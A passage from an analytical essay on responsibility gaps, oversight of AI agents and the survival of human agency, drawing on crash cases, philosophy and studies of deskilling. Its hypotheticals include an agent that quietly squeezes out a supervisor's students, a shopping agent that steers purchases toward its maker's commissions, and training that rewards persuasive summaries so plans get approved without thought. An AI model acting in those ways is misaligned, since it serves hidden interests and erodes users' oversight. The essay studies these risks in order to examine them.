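Tracing is harder to judge at Knight. Apparently no one there realised that Power Peg was still on the server and would run without stopping. If the condition requires a person who actually understood the danger, there was a gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept someone who was "in the position to understand" it. Senior managers could have ordered tests, a second check of the installation and an inventory of old code, so on that reading there was no gap. Applying this wording requires a standard for how much people should have found out, similar to the one courts already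 use to judge negligence.

### What interviews with Tesla drivers can add

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied the theory to interviews with 103 Tesla users. Partial automation is a good test of the theory because the car and the driver share the driving. An earlier conference paper, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), used interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software to compare the degree of meaningful human control with how safe drivers felt and how much they trusted the car.

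Interviews suit the tracing condition, which concerns what drivers understand about the car and about their own responsibility. They are weaker evidence about tracking, because a driver can report that the car braked for no apparent reason but usually can't tell what it had detected or what it would have done on an empty road. Researchers would need the car's own data to find that out.

Trust is a poor substitute for either condition. In Trent Victor's test-track experiment, many of the drivers who crashed had apparently trusted the car to avoid the obstacle.

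### Whose reasons a system should follow

The tracking condition does not specify what counts as a reason. A driver who is late for work has a motive to speed, but a child playing near the road is a reason to slow down whether or not the driver cares. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that systems must track normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates their users. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept this refinement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

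Veluwenkamp himself raised a difficulty with using tracking to assign responsibility. The driver, the manufacturer and the regulator all have the same reason for wanting the car to slow down, which is the child's safety. If the car slows down, its behaviour does not show whose reason it was following, so tracking cannot be used to identify who is responsible for the car. One solution is to use tracking only to judge how the system behaves and to leave responsibility entirely to tracing. Baum and colleagues instead connect reasons to roles. For example, the head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger does not have.

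One proposal for overseeing AI agents uses the example of a woman who supervises students. Her agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering some and declining meetings on her behalf. If she approved every action, the agent would save her little time. Watching for problems afterwards would not tell the agent what she cares about. Over a week it might decline many requests from students, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary, until the students had lost most of their supervision.

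In anticipatory oversight, the person overseeing the agent writes down beforehand what it should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask her. Baum and colleagues call this document a normative agenda. After the agent has worked for a while, she examines the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda. In this case she would discover that she had never written down how important her students are.

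Baum and colleagues' proposal resembles Ghanem's scheme of permission in advance and audit afterwards, but adds a theory of responsibility. They argue that the people affected by harm can demand an explanation from the person who sets the agenda if the harm falls within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. She might justify what happened by showing that it was right, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about the problem. If she can do neither, she may be to blame.

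The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues, following work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, reply that the opportunity can come earlier. The head of the research group could not have foreseen the particular leak of a confidential draft, but she could take precautions against leaks in general. That opportunity is enough for her to owe an explanation, but it does not make her blameworthy.

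Baum and colleagues also hold that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If the agent's software ignored a clear instruction, its provider would also be accountable, and both would owe a full explanation.

The account therefore ensures that someone owes an explanation, but it explicitly leaves open who must pay. It also covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents, whereas in most of the cases here several organisations shared control.

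Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a trial, so there is little evidence that their proposal works in practice. They concede that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could create only the appearance of control, and that the work may be too demanding for someone without support. An agenda that relies heavily on asking for approval could also fail as the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment did, because people often approve what they are asked about. In response to such failures, Baum and colleagues say people should wait to use a high-risk agent until they can oversee it properly.

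### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, whom automation had left to deal with a confusing situation.

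A responsibility gap, where no one can fairly take the blame, can lead to a crumple zone, where someone takes too much of it. People who want a culprit and can't find one may blame whoever was nearest.

If the pattern were general, the person closest to the controls would usually have received the heaviest punishment. The record is more mixed.

| Case | Person closest to the controls | What happened to that person officially | Who else answered |
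|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Air traffic controller | Nothing before his death | Courts convicted four managers and held Germany liable |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | US Central Command found that they had followed the rules | No one known |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director | An Army board recommended a reprimand | No one known |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technician | Nothing in the SEC's order | The company paid a penalty |
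| Tempe, 2018 | Safety driver | Convicted of endangerment | Uber settled with the family |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Driver | A jury put 67 per cent of the fault on him | Tesla received 33 per cent of the fault and punitive damages |

The Tempe crash fits best, since Vasquez bore a disproportionate share of the consequences while the company that had designed the car and the staffing faced no charges. It is still an imperfect example of someone with little control, because she could have put her phone away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

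The F/A-18 case partly fits. The system's set-up had obscured the effect of the tactical director's order, and the proposed reprimand focused on whether there had been time to abort the missile. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but still held the manufacturer partly responsible.

At Knight, the company paid and the technician was not named. After Überlingen, the criminal court held managers responsible, but a bereaved father had killed the controller, so official findings do not capture everything that happens to a person whom others blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado escaped blame, but the Tornado's two airmen died, and no one else is known to have been held accountable for the faulty criteria or the missing codes. That case looks less like a crumple zone, in which an operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, than a failure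 to hold anyone responsible.

Six prominent cases cannot show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that it matters who had a legal duty beforehand. The market access rule made the broker responsible for Knight's orders, so regulators had an obvious party to pursue. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives.

An approval step can also create a crumple zone if the person named as approver has no power. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software carries on, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the software can do next. An employer that uses only an advisory review should not blame the reviewer for an action the reviewer rejected.

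### Are existing practices enough?

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, doubt that AI creates a serious new responsibility gap. On this view, sometimes called deflationary, societies have long had several ways of dealing with harms that nobody controlled at the moment they happened.

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care beforehand. A company that knows its machine is unpredictable can be negligent for using it near people, even if it could not predict the particular accident. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm even if they were not at fault, as is often the case with dangerous animals and defective products. People can also take responsibility voluntarily by apologising, compensating the victim and changing what they do. If everyone took proper care and the harm still happened, one answer is that it was an accident and nobody deserves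 blame.

In most of the cases, responsibility can be traced to earlier decisions. Skyguide's managers tolerated a dangerous night shift, Uber removed the second employee from its test cars, and Knight lacked a procedure for checking its installations. All three companies had weeks or months in which to act. The speed of the later events made intervention difficult but did not remove responsibility for what was decided earlier.

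Defenders of the gap can answer that these practices serve different purposes. Strict liability compensates victims without establishing that anyone did wrong. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but no one deserves it. Calling the harm an accident may be correct but still not satisfy them, and the pressure to find a culprit then falls on whoever is available.

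Danaher describes what people want, which does not by itself show that they ought to have it. A society could reasonably compensate victims generously and punish nobody for a true accident. That would be harder to accept for weapons, where the state chose to use deadly force, than for a rare fault in a carefully tested car.

In practice, existing institutions may lack the capacity to keep up with automated decisions. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that producing another automated decision requires very few resources, while investigating a disputed one still takes a person's time. It cites reports that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, one doctor could reject 3,000 claims in an hour. If 2 per cent of those patients appealed and each appeal took an hour, the company would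 need 60 hours of work to hear them.

Someone had signed those decisions and the patients could appeal, so formally there was no gap in accountability. Stanford Law School proposes a more demanding test. The affected person must be able to contest the decision, get an explanation and have the decision corrected, and the capacity for this must grow with the number of decisions. An organisation that makes 100 times as many decisions should be able to say who will investigate 100 times as many complaints.

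The deflationary reply is also hard to apply to harm that arises from many separate decisions. The crash of May 2010 is the clearest example among these cases. Negligence requires that someone fell below a standard of care, but a court may find no one who did, or several people whose small mistakes do not together explain the crash. Regulators can still impose new duties on exchanges, as they did with price bands, but this fixes only part of the cause and assigns no blame for the crash.

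### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain point no system for assigning responsibility to individuals can work. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They lay down four axioms:

1. Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome may have a share.
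2. Foreseeability: nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent, such as a trader and a program that react to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy of the loop's least autonomous agent.

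The rest is simple arithmetic. The shares of everyone in the loop can add up to no more than

*number of members × (1 − lowest autonomy).*

If this is less than 1, the shares cannot reach 100 per cent. Individual accountability is therefore impossible, according to the theorem, when

*lowest autonomy > 1 − 1 ÷ number of members.*

For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If the least autonomous agent scores 0.72, each member can have a share of at most 28 per cent. The three shares then total at most 84 per cent, so at least 16 per cent belongs to no one. In the paper's own example of a trading firm, the lowest autonomy is 0.621, slightly below the threshold. If people review the AI's output but the AI does not react to them, there is no loop, and the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy.

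The limit on foresight is a weak point in the proof. Suppose a loop of three fully autonomous members causes a loss on 40 per cent of days, and none of them knows anything about what the others will do. Each can still learn from past records that the chance of a loss is 40 per cent. But the theorem sets their foresight at zero, because it equates having no information about the other members with being unable to assign the outcome any probability. With 40 per cent each, the shares could add up to 120 per cent, which is more than enough. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit omits it.

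Tibebu and Shemtaga also report that 3,000 simulated groups behaved exactly as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent. The simulation calculated the missing share from the same formula, so it could hardly have produced a different result.

Even if someone repaired the proof, the axioms would describe few real institutions. The foreseeability axiom is the least realistic. A drunk driver may have only a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on one journey, but no court would limit the driver's responsibility for a death to 0.1 per cent. Courts ask whether people should have foreseen a type of harm and taken care to avoid it, and strict liability does not require even that.

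Completeness fits some legal practice. For example, the Florida jury assigned the driver and Tesla shares that added up to 100 per cent. But under joint and several liability, which many legal systems use for harm that cannot be divided, a victim may claim the whole amount from any one responsible party. Baum and colleagues also reject fixed shares for the duty to explain.

The model also leaves out the people courts often consider most responsible. It defines critical outcomes as those that only members of the loop can affect, and it treats the loop's structure as fixed. So a manager who decided the staffing, or a company that connected the program to the market, is outside the loop and gets no share of responsibility. By that standard, the Swiss court could not have convicted Skyguide's managers if the fatal outcome had arisen in such a loop.

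Below the threshold, the theorem is too permissive because it allows AI agents to hold shares of accountability. If the loop in the trading example consists of a person and two programs, the person's share cannot exceed 37.9 per cent, so the programs would have to hold at least 62.1 per cent. The model would treat this as legitimate, although the programs cannot compensate anyone or suffer a penalty.

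Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their result disappears if a group can be responsible for what it causes together. Companies are groups of this kind, and the law has long allowed people to sue them. The paper's suggestion about how to structure oversight is more useful. When an AI agent and its reviewers adapt to each other, investigators may struggle to separate their effects. Organisations can avoid some of that difficulty by keeping the agent from seeing and reacting to its reviewers' responses while the reviewers are still deciding.

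## Whether individual agency survives

Individual agency is separate from accountability. A company could name someone to answer for every action its software takes and still leave its employees with little say in their own work. "Agency" can also mean several things.

### Three things people mean by agency

A person who claims agency may mean that they feel in control, that they can change the outcome, or that they are acting on aims they endorse. Someone making tea has all three, since they feel that they are doing it, can stop at any time and want the tea. The three usually go together, but machines can leave a person with some and not others.

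One man in the muscle experiments felt fully in control of taps that the stimulator had often started before he did.

The bankers and personnel staff in the European Commission's discrimination experiment could change the outcome, because they were free to reject any recommendation. But in interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Any of them who personally cared more about fairness had used that freedom to serve the company's aims instead of their own.

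The student pilot who blacked out over Arizona had no feeling of control and no way to change what his F-16 did. Auto GCAS still served an aim he surely endorsed, which was to stay alive.

People can feel in control while a machine decides, so that feeling is an unreliable guide for oversight. It is harder to tell whether they can still change outcomes and pursue their own aims when they delegate the fast decisions.

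### Intentions at three timescales

*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) describes three levels of intention. A distal intention sets a goal and a rough plan, sometimes years ahead. A proximal intention starts the action and fits the plan to the situation, at the speed of conscious perception and thought. A motor intention sets the details of the movement and corrects them faster than the person can notice. A tennis player might decide in spring to enter a tournament and decide during a rally to aim for the far corner, while a motor intention sets the angle of her wrist without her consciously deciding it.

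The distal intention stays active once the movement begins. It keeps the action in line with the person's reasons and values, so she can change course if she notices a bad side effect. But Pacherie adds that extremely fast actions may leave very little room for conscious control while they are under way.

She cites an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which people pointed at a green target that sometimes changed as their hand set off. They were supposed to follow the target if it jumped, but stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, people's hands followed the jump instead of stopping. In other experiments, people corrected their aim without noticing that the target had moved.

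These results are a good starting point for arguing that agency survives. If agency required a conscious decision at every moment, people would not have it even over their own arms. A movement can be a person's own because it serves a goal she set and she can redirect it over a longer period. The pointing experiment also shows a limit, since for a fraction of a second people's hands moved in a way those people had meant to avoid.

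Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), explains why people decide things in advance. Deliberation takes time, which is often scarce at the moment of action, so deciding early lets people act later on the basis of careful thought. Plans also help people coordinate. In his example, a man who plans to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to reach the airport. Because he has also arranged to see a friend that afternoon, he can rule out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits.

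Plans are useful only if people do not keep reopening them. Bratman judges habits of reconsidering by their long-term effects, and concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out a plan even when, on reflection, the person would have had good reason to drop it. For example, a commuter might spend five minutes every morning reconsidering her route, and one morning in ten find a faster one that saves 20 minutes. Over ten mornings she would spend 50 minutes to save 20, so she would do better to stick to her usual route, even though it is the wrong choice one day in ten.

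A person can exercise more agency by setting a trading firm's exposure limit than by approving an order in three seconds.

### Choosing in advance to be overruled

Bratman's planner can still change his mind, but some arrangements remove that option. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. Similarly, some psychiatric patients sign statements asking doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time.

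An action that a person agreed to beforehand expresses their agency only if their later judgement is worse than their earlier one. Ulysses knew that the song would distort his judgement, and a fighter pilot knows that a hard turn can disorient him. By contrast, when the muscle stimulator's timer made people tap at a red light that meant "don't", their judgement was still sound, and the tap served neither their earlier aim nor their present one.

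The person must also be able to end the arrangement once the danger has passed, and must understand it beforehand. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had little chance to understand theirs in advance, and a user who clicks through new terms of service to keep an AI assistant working is in a similar position.

How much control the person gives up also matters. Ulysses gave it up for one stretch of sea, and Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds. Someone who lets an agent run her correspondence indefinitely cannot foresee most of the times it will act against her wishes, so her original consent justifies less.

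### A notebook, a child and a self-driving car

Some philosophers would question whether relying on a machine hands anything over to an outsider. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process outside the head can be part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head. They cite research on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen to see whether it fits.

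Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They give four reasons why the notebook counts as part of his mind:

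- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers consider the last condition debatable. If their theory is right, a familiar memory aid or brain implant could be part of the person who acts, and relying on it would not reduce that person's agency.

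The theory fits an AI agent less well. Otto's notebook stores what he put there, whereas an agent that answers messages overnight makes choices its owner has never considered. A system that fits the theory better is also harder for its user to oversee, because the third condition is that the user accepts its contents automatically. This helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but in someone who is supposed to check a machine, the same behaviour is automation bias.

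In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) treats the machine as a separate agent under human supervision. A self-driving car pursues goals, follows rules and defers to people who can stop or modify it, but it cannot defend its actions or respond to criticism as a responsible adult can. Nyholm compares it to a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked and is watching. The child may do most of the raking, but the two act together on the parent's initiative. Similarly, a car that drives someone to the shops takes part in something that person decided to do.

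Critics object that machines lack the abilities needed for real collaboration, and that people just use them as instruments. But the user's agency is much the same whether the machine is a collaborator or an instrument, because in both cases the person sets the goal and the machine helps achieve it.

Nyholm's account is better at showing that people are in charge than at showing which people. He notes that the traveller may choose the goal while the car company determines how the car pursues it. To identify who is responsible, he would ask who can start or stop the car, whose driving preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. If the company monitors and updates the car remotely, it would be the answer to several of these questions. Nyholm also limits his account to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and accepts that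 losing that control could create genuine responsibility gaps.

A passenger who only wanted to reach the shops loses little agency by choosing only the destination. Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than permission prompts, so they also seem to care more about what the software does than about each step. People lose more in work such as teaching or writing, where their aims include how they do it.

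### Whose ends the system serves

The comparison between machines and muscles has a serious weakness. A tennis player develops her reflexes through her own practice, and nobody else can replace them overnight. A company can change an AI system that quickly, and may design it to serve the company's ends as well as the user's.

A shopping agent might find good products but, whenever two are almost equal, buy the one that pays its maker a commission. The user could inspect 100 purchases and find nothing wrong with any of them. Even though she could cancel each one, her money would still go where the maker preferred.

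Clark and Chalmers's theory is not very reassuring here. They leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had inserted into his notebook. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If so, secretly changing an assistant that someone depends on would be a little like tampering with her memory.

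Defenders can reply that parents, employers and advertisers also shape people's habits, and that a bad habit can be harder to change than a software setting. The difference between a habit and an assistant is one of degree, and better design could reduce it. Users would have more control over an assistant if they could see whose interests it served, refuse changes, and move to a competitor without losing their records.

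Systems can also change what their users want. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes people adjusting their expectations to software that recommends some options and filters out others. In Bratman's account, a person's own plans filter her options. When software filters them first, she may follow her plans faithfully without learning that a better option existed. People have always chosen from options set by others, but an AI assistant can change the options for each person and learn from what they accept.

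Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how training could make this worse. Developers often use human feedback to train AI systems and may treat approval as a sign of success. Suppose an alert user approves 90 per cent of an agent's good plans and 20 per cent of its bad ones. Her approvals help the system learn to plan well. A tired user who approves 95 per cent of both provides no information about which plans are good. If the tired user is slightly more likely to approve a plan with a confident summary, training on her approvals will teach the system to write confident summaries, which make the next plan easier to approve without thinking.

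Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not show that it has occurred. They do cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions lost touch with reality, although the users rated those conversations favourably. This research supports their narrower claim that users' approval is weak evidence that a system serves them well.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

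People need to know a job well to set good limits on a machine that does it. Bainbridge warned that plant operators would lose this knowledge, and Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking and vigilance that supervision requires, and that beginners may never develop either.

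They rely on other people's research, some of which supports the claim only weakly. One study recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found less connectivity between brain regions in those using a chatbot. This suggests that the chatbot users did less mental work during the task, but not that they became worse at writing or at checking what others write.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and asks the person to authorise actions along the way. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out, and their argument that AI is improving too fast for people to adapt is a prediction.

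More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to detect growths, then used it on some days and not on others.

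The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced. Nineteen doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience carried out the rest.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
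| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Average adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). The fall in the average number of adenomas was not statistically significant, and the figure for advanced adenomas hardly changed.

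The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were still 31 per cent lower than before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remained. She could not tell whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could affect how much they found. Their overall detection rate of 25.7 per cent was well below the US target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

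The colonoscopy study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so something else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about blaming AI alone. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring.

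If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their behaviour rather than lost their skill. Three months is a short time to forget decades of practice. Zhou mentions an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes moved less when detection software was on. Doctors who had got used to the software's help may have searched less thoroughly without it. That habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill, but it could harm patients in the meantime.

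A fall in unaided performance may also be acceptable if overall detection improves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that, compared with before AI arrived, the share of examinations in which doctors find growths is 8 points higher with AI and 6 points lower without it. Overall detection then improves if doctors use AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But if the 8 points are measured against unaided performance that has already fallen, doctors with AI are only 2 points better than they were originally, and they have to use it in more than 75 per cent of examinations to improve overall detection.

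An overseer cannot rely on the average in this way, because their own skill matters most when the machine is wrong. But spotting a growth is different from setting limits, and an engineer who has stopped writing code may still know which database must never be deleted. The colonoscopy study makes Mitchell and colleagues' concern more plausible but does not test whether years of delegation lead people to set worse limits.

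Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. Both practices would take time from the faster work that employers bought the system for, and early evidence suggests users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

### Losing influence one reasonable step at a time

People could keep their skills and still lose influence if institutions stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withdraw their labour or refuse an order have some power over both.

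As AI systems take over this work, institutions have less reason to respond to people. This can happen without an AI system seizing power or anyone making a foolish decision. A firm may automate because its competitors have, and a government may automate to deliver services more cheaply. These changes can reinforce one another, for example if firms that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

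*Delegation Without Living Governance* makes a similar point about a single company. A chief executive may set the strategy, but if an AI system carries it out through thousands of decisions that nobody reviews, much of the executive's authority is nominal. The paper also stresses that large failures often develop through gradual drift rather than a single decision.

One reply is that people would keep their votes, their property and their power to make laws. Pensioners, for example, influence governments and companies without working for them. If AI systems were trustworthy, people could also use them to detect a loss of influence and organise against it.

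This reply is persuasive as long as institutions enforce those rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions may have less reason to enforce people's rights once they no longer depend on those people. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent, since many give their citizens little say. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That suggests people should secure their rights before institutions stop needing their work. The seven cases cannot establish what will happen to whole societies.

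### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Surveys of user satisfaction would be weak evidence that people keep their agency, because a user can be satisfied whether a system is carrying out her aims or gradually changing them.

To test for loss of skill, an employer could randomly assign staff to work with AI every day, every day but one each week, or never. After a year, everyone would do some work unaided and write limits for an AI agent facing an unfamiliar task. If the people who always used AI wrote limits as good as everyone else's, Mitchell and colleagues' argument would look much weaker. If they wrote worse limits but the people who worked one day a week without AI did not, the loss of skill would be real but preventable.

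An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether overseers become less attentive over time. It would need about 95 planted errors in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 60 to 40 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that monitoring overseers is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance.

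Changes in aims are harder to measure. Researchers could ask people to record what they want before seeing an assistant's suggestions, then compare this with what they choose. A change would not prove manipulation, because good advice also changes minds. So the researchers would also need to show people the options the assistant had left out, tell them who profited from the choice, and ask whether they still endorsed their choice. If most did, the assistant would probably have helped them pursue their own aims.

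Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs evidence about institutions. Researchers could follow comparable public agencies as they automate at different rates and record how often complaints, appeals and votes change what the agencies do. If people's objections had as much effect in heavily automated agencies as in less automated ones, the argument would be weaker. The comparison would take years and require records from before the agencies automated.
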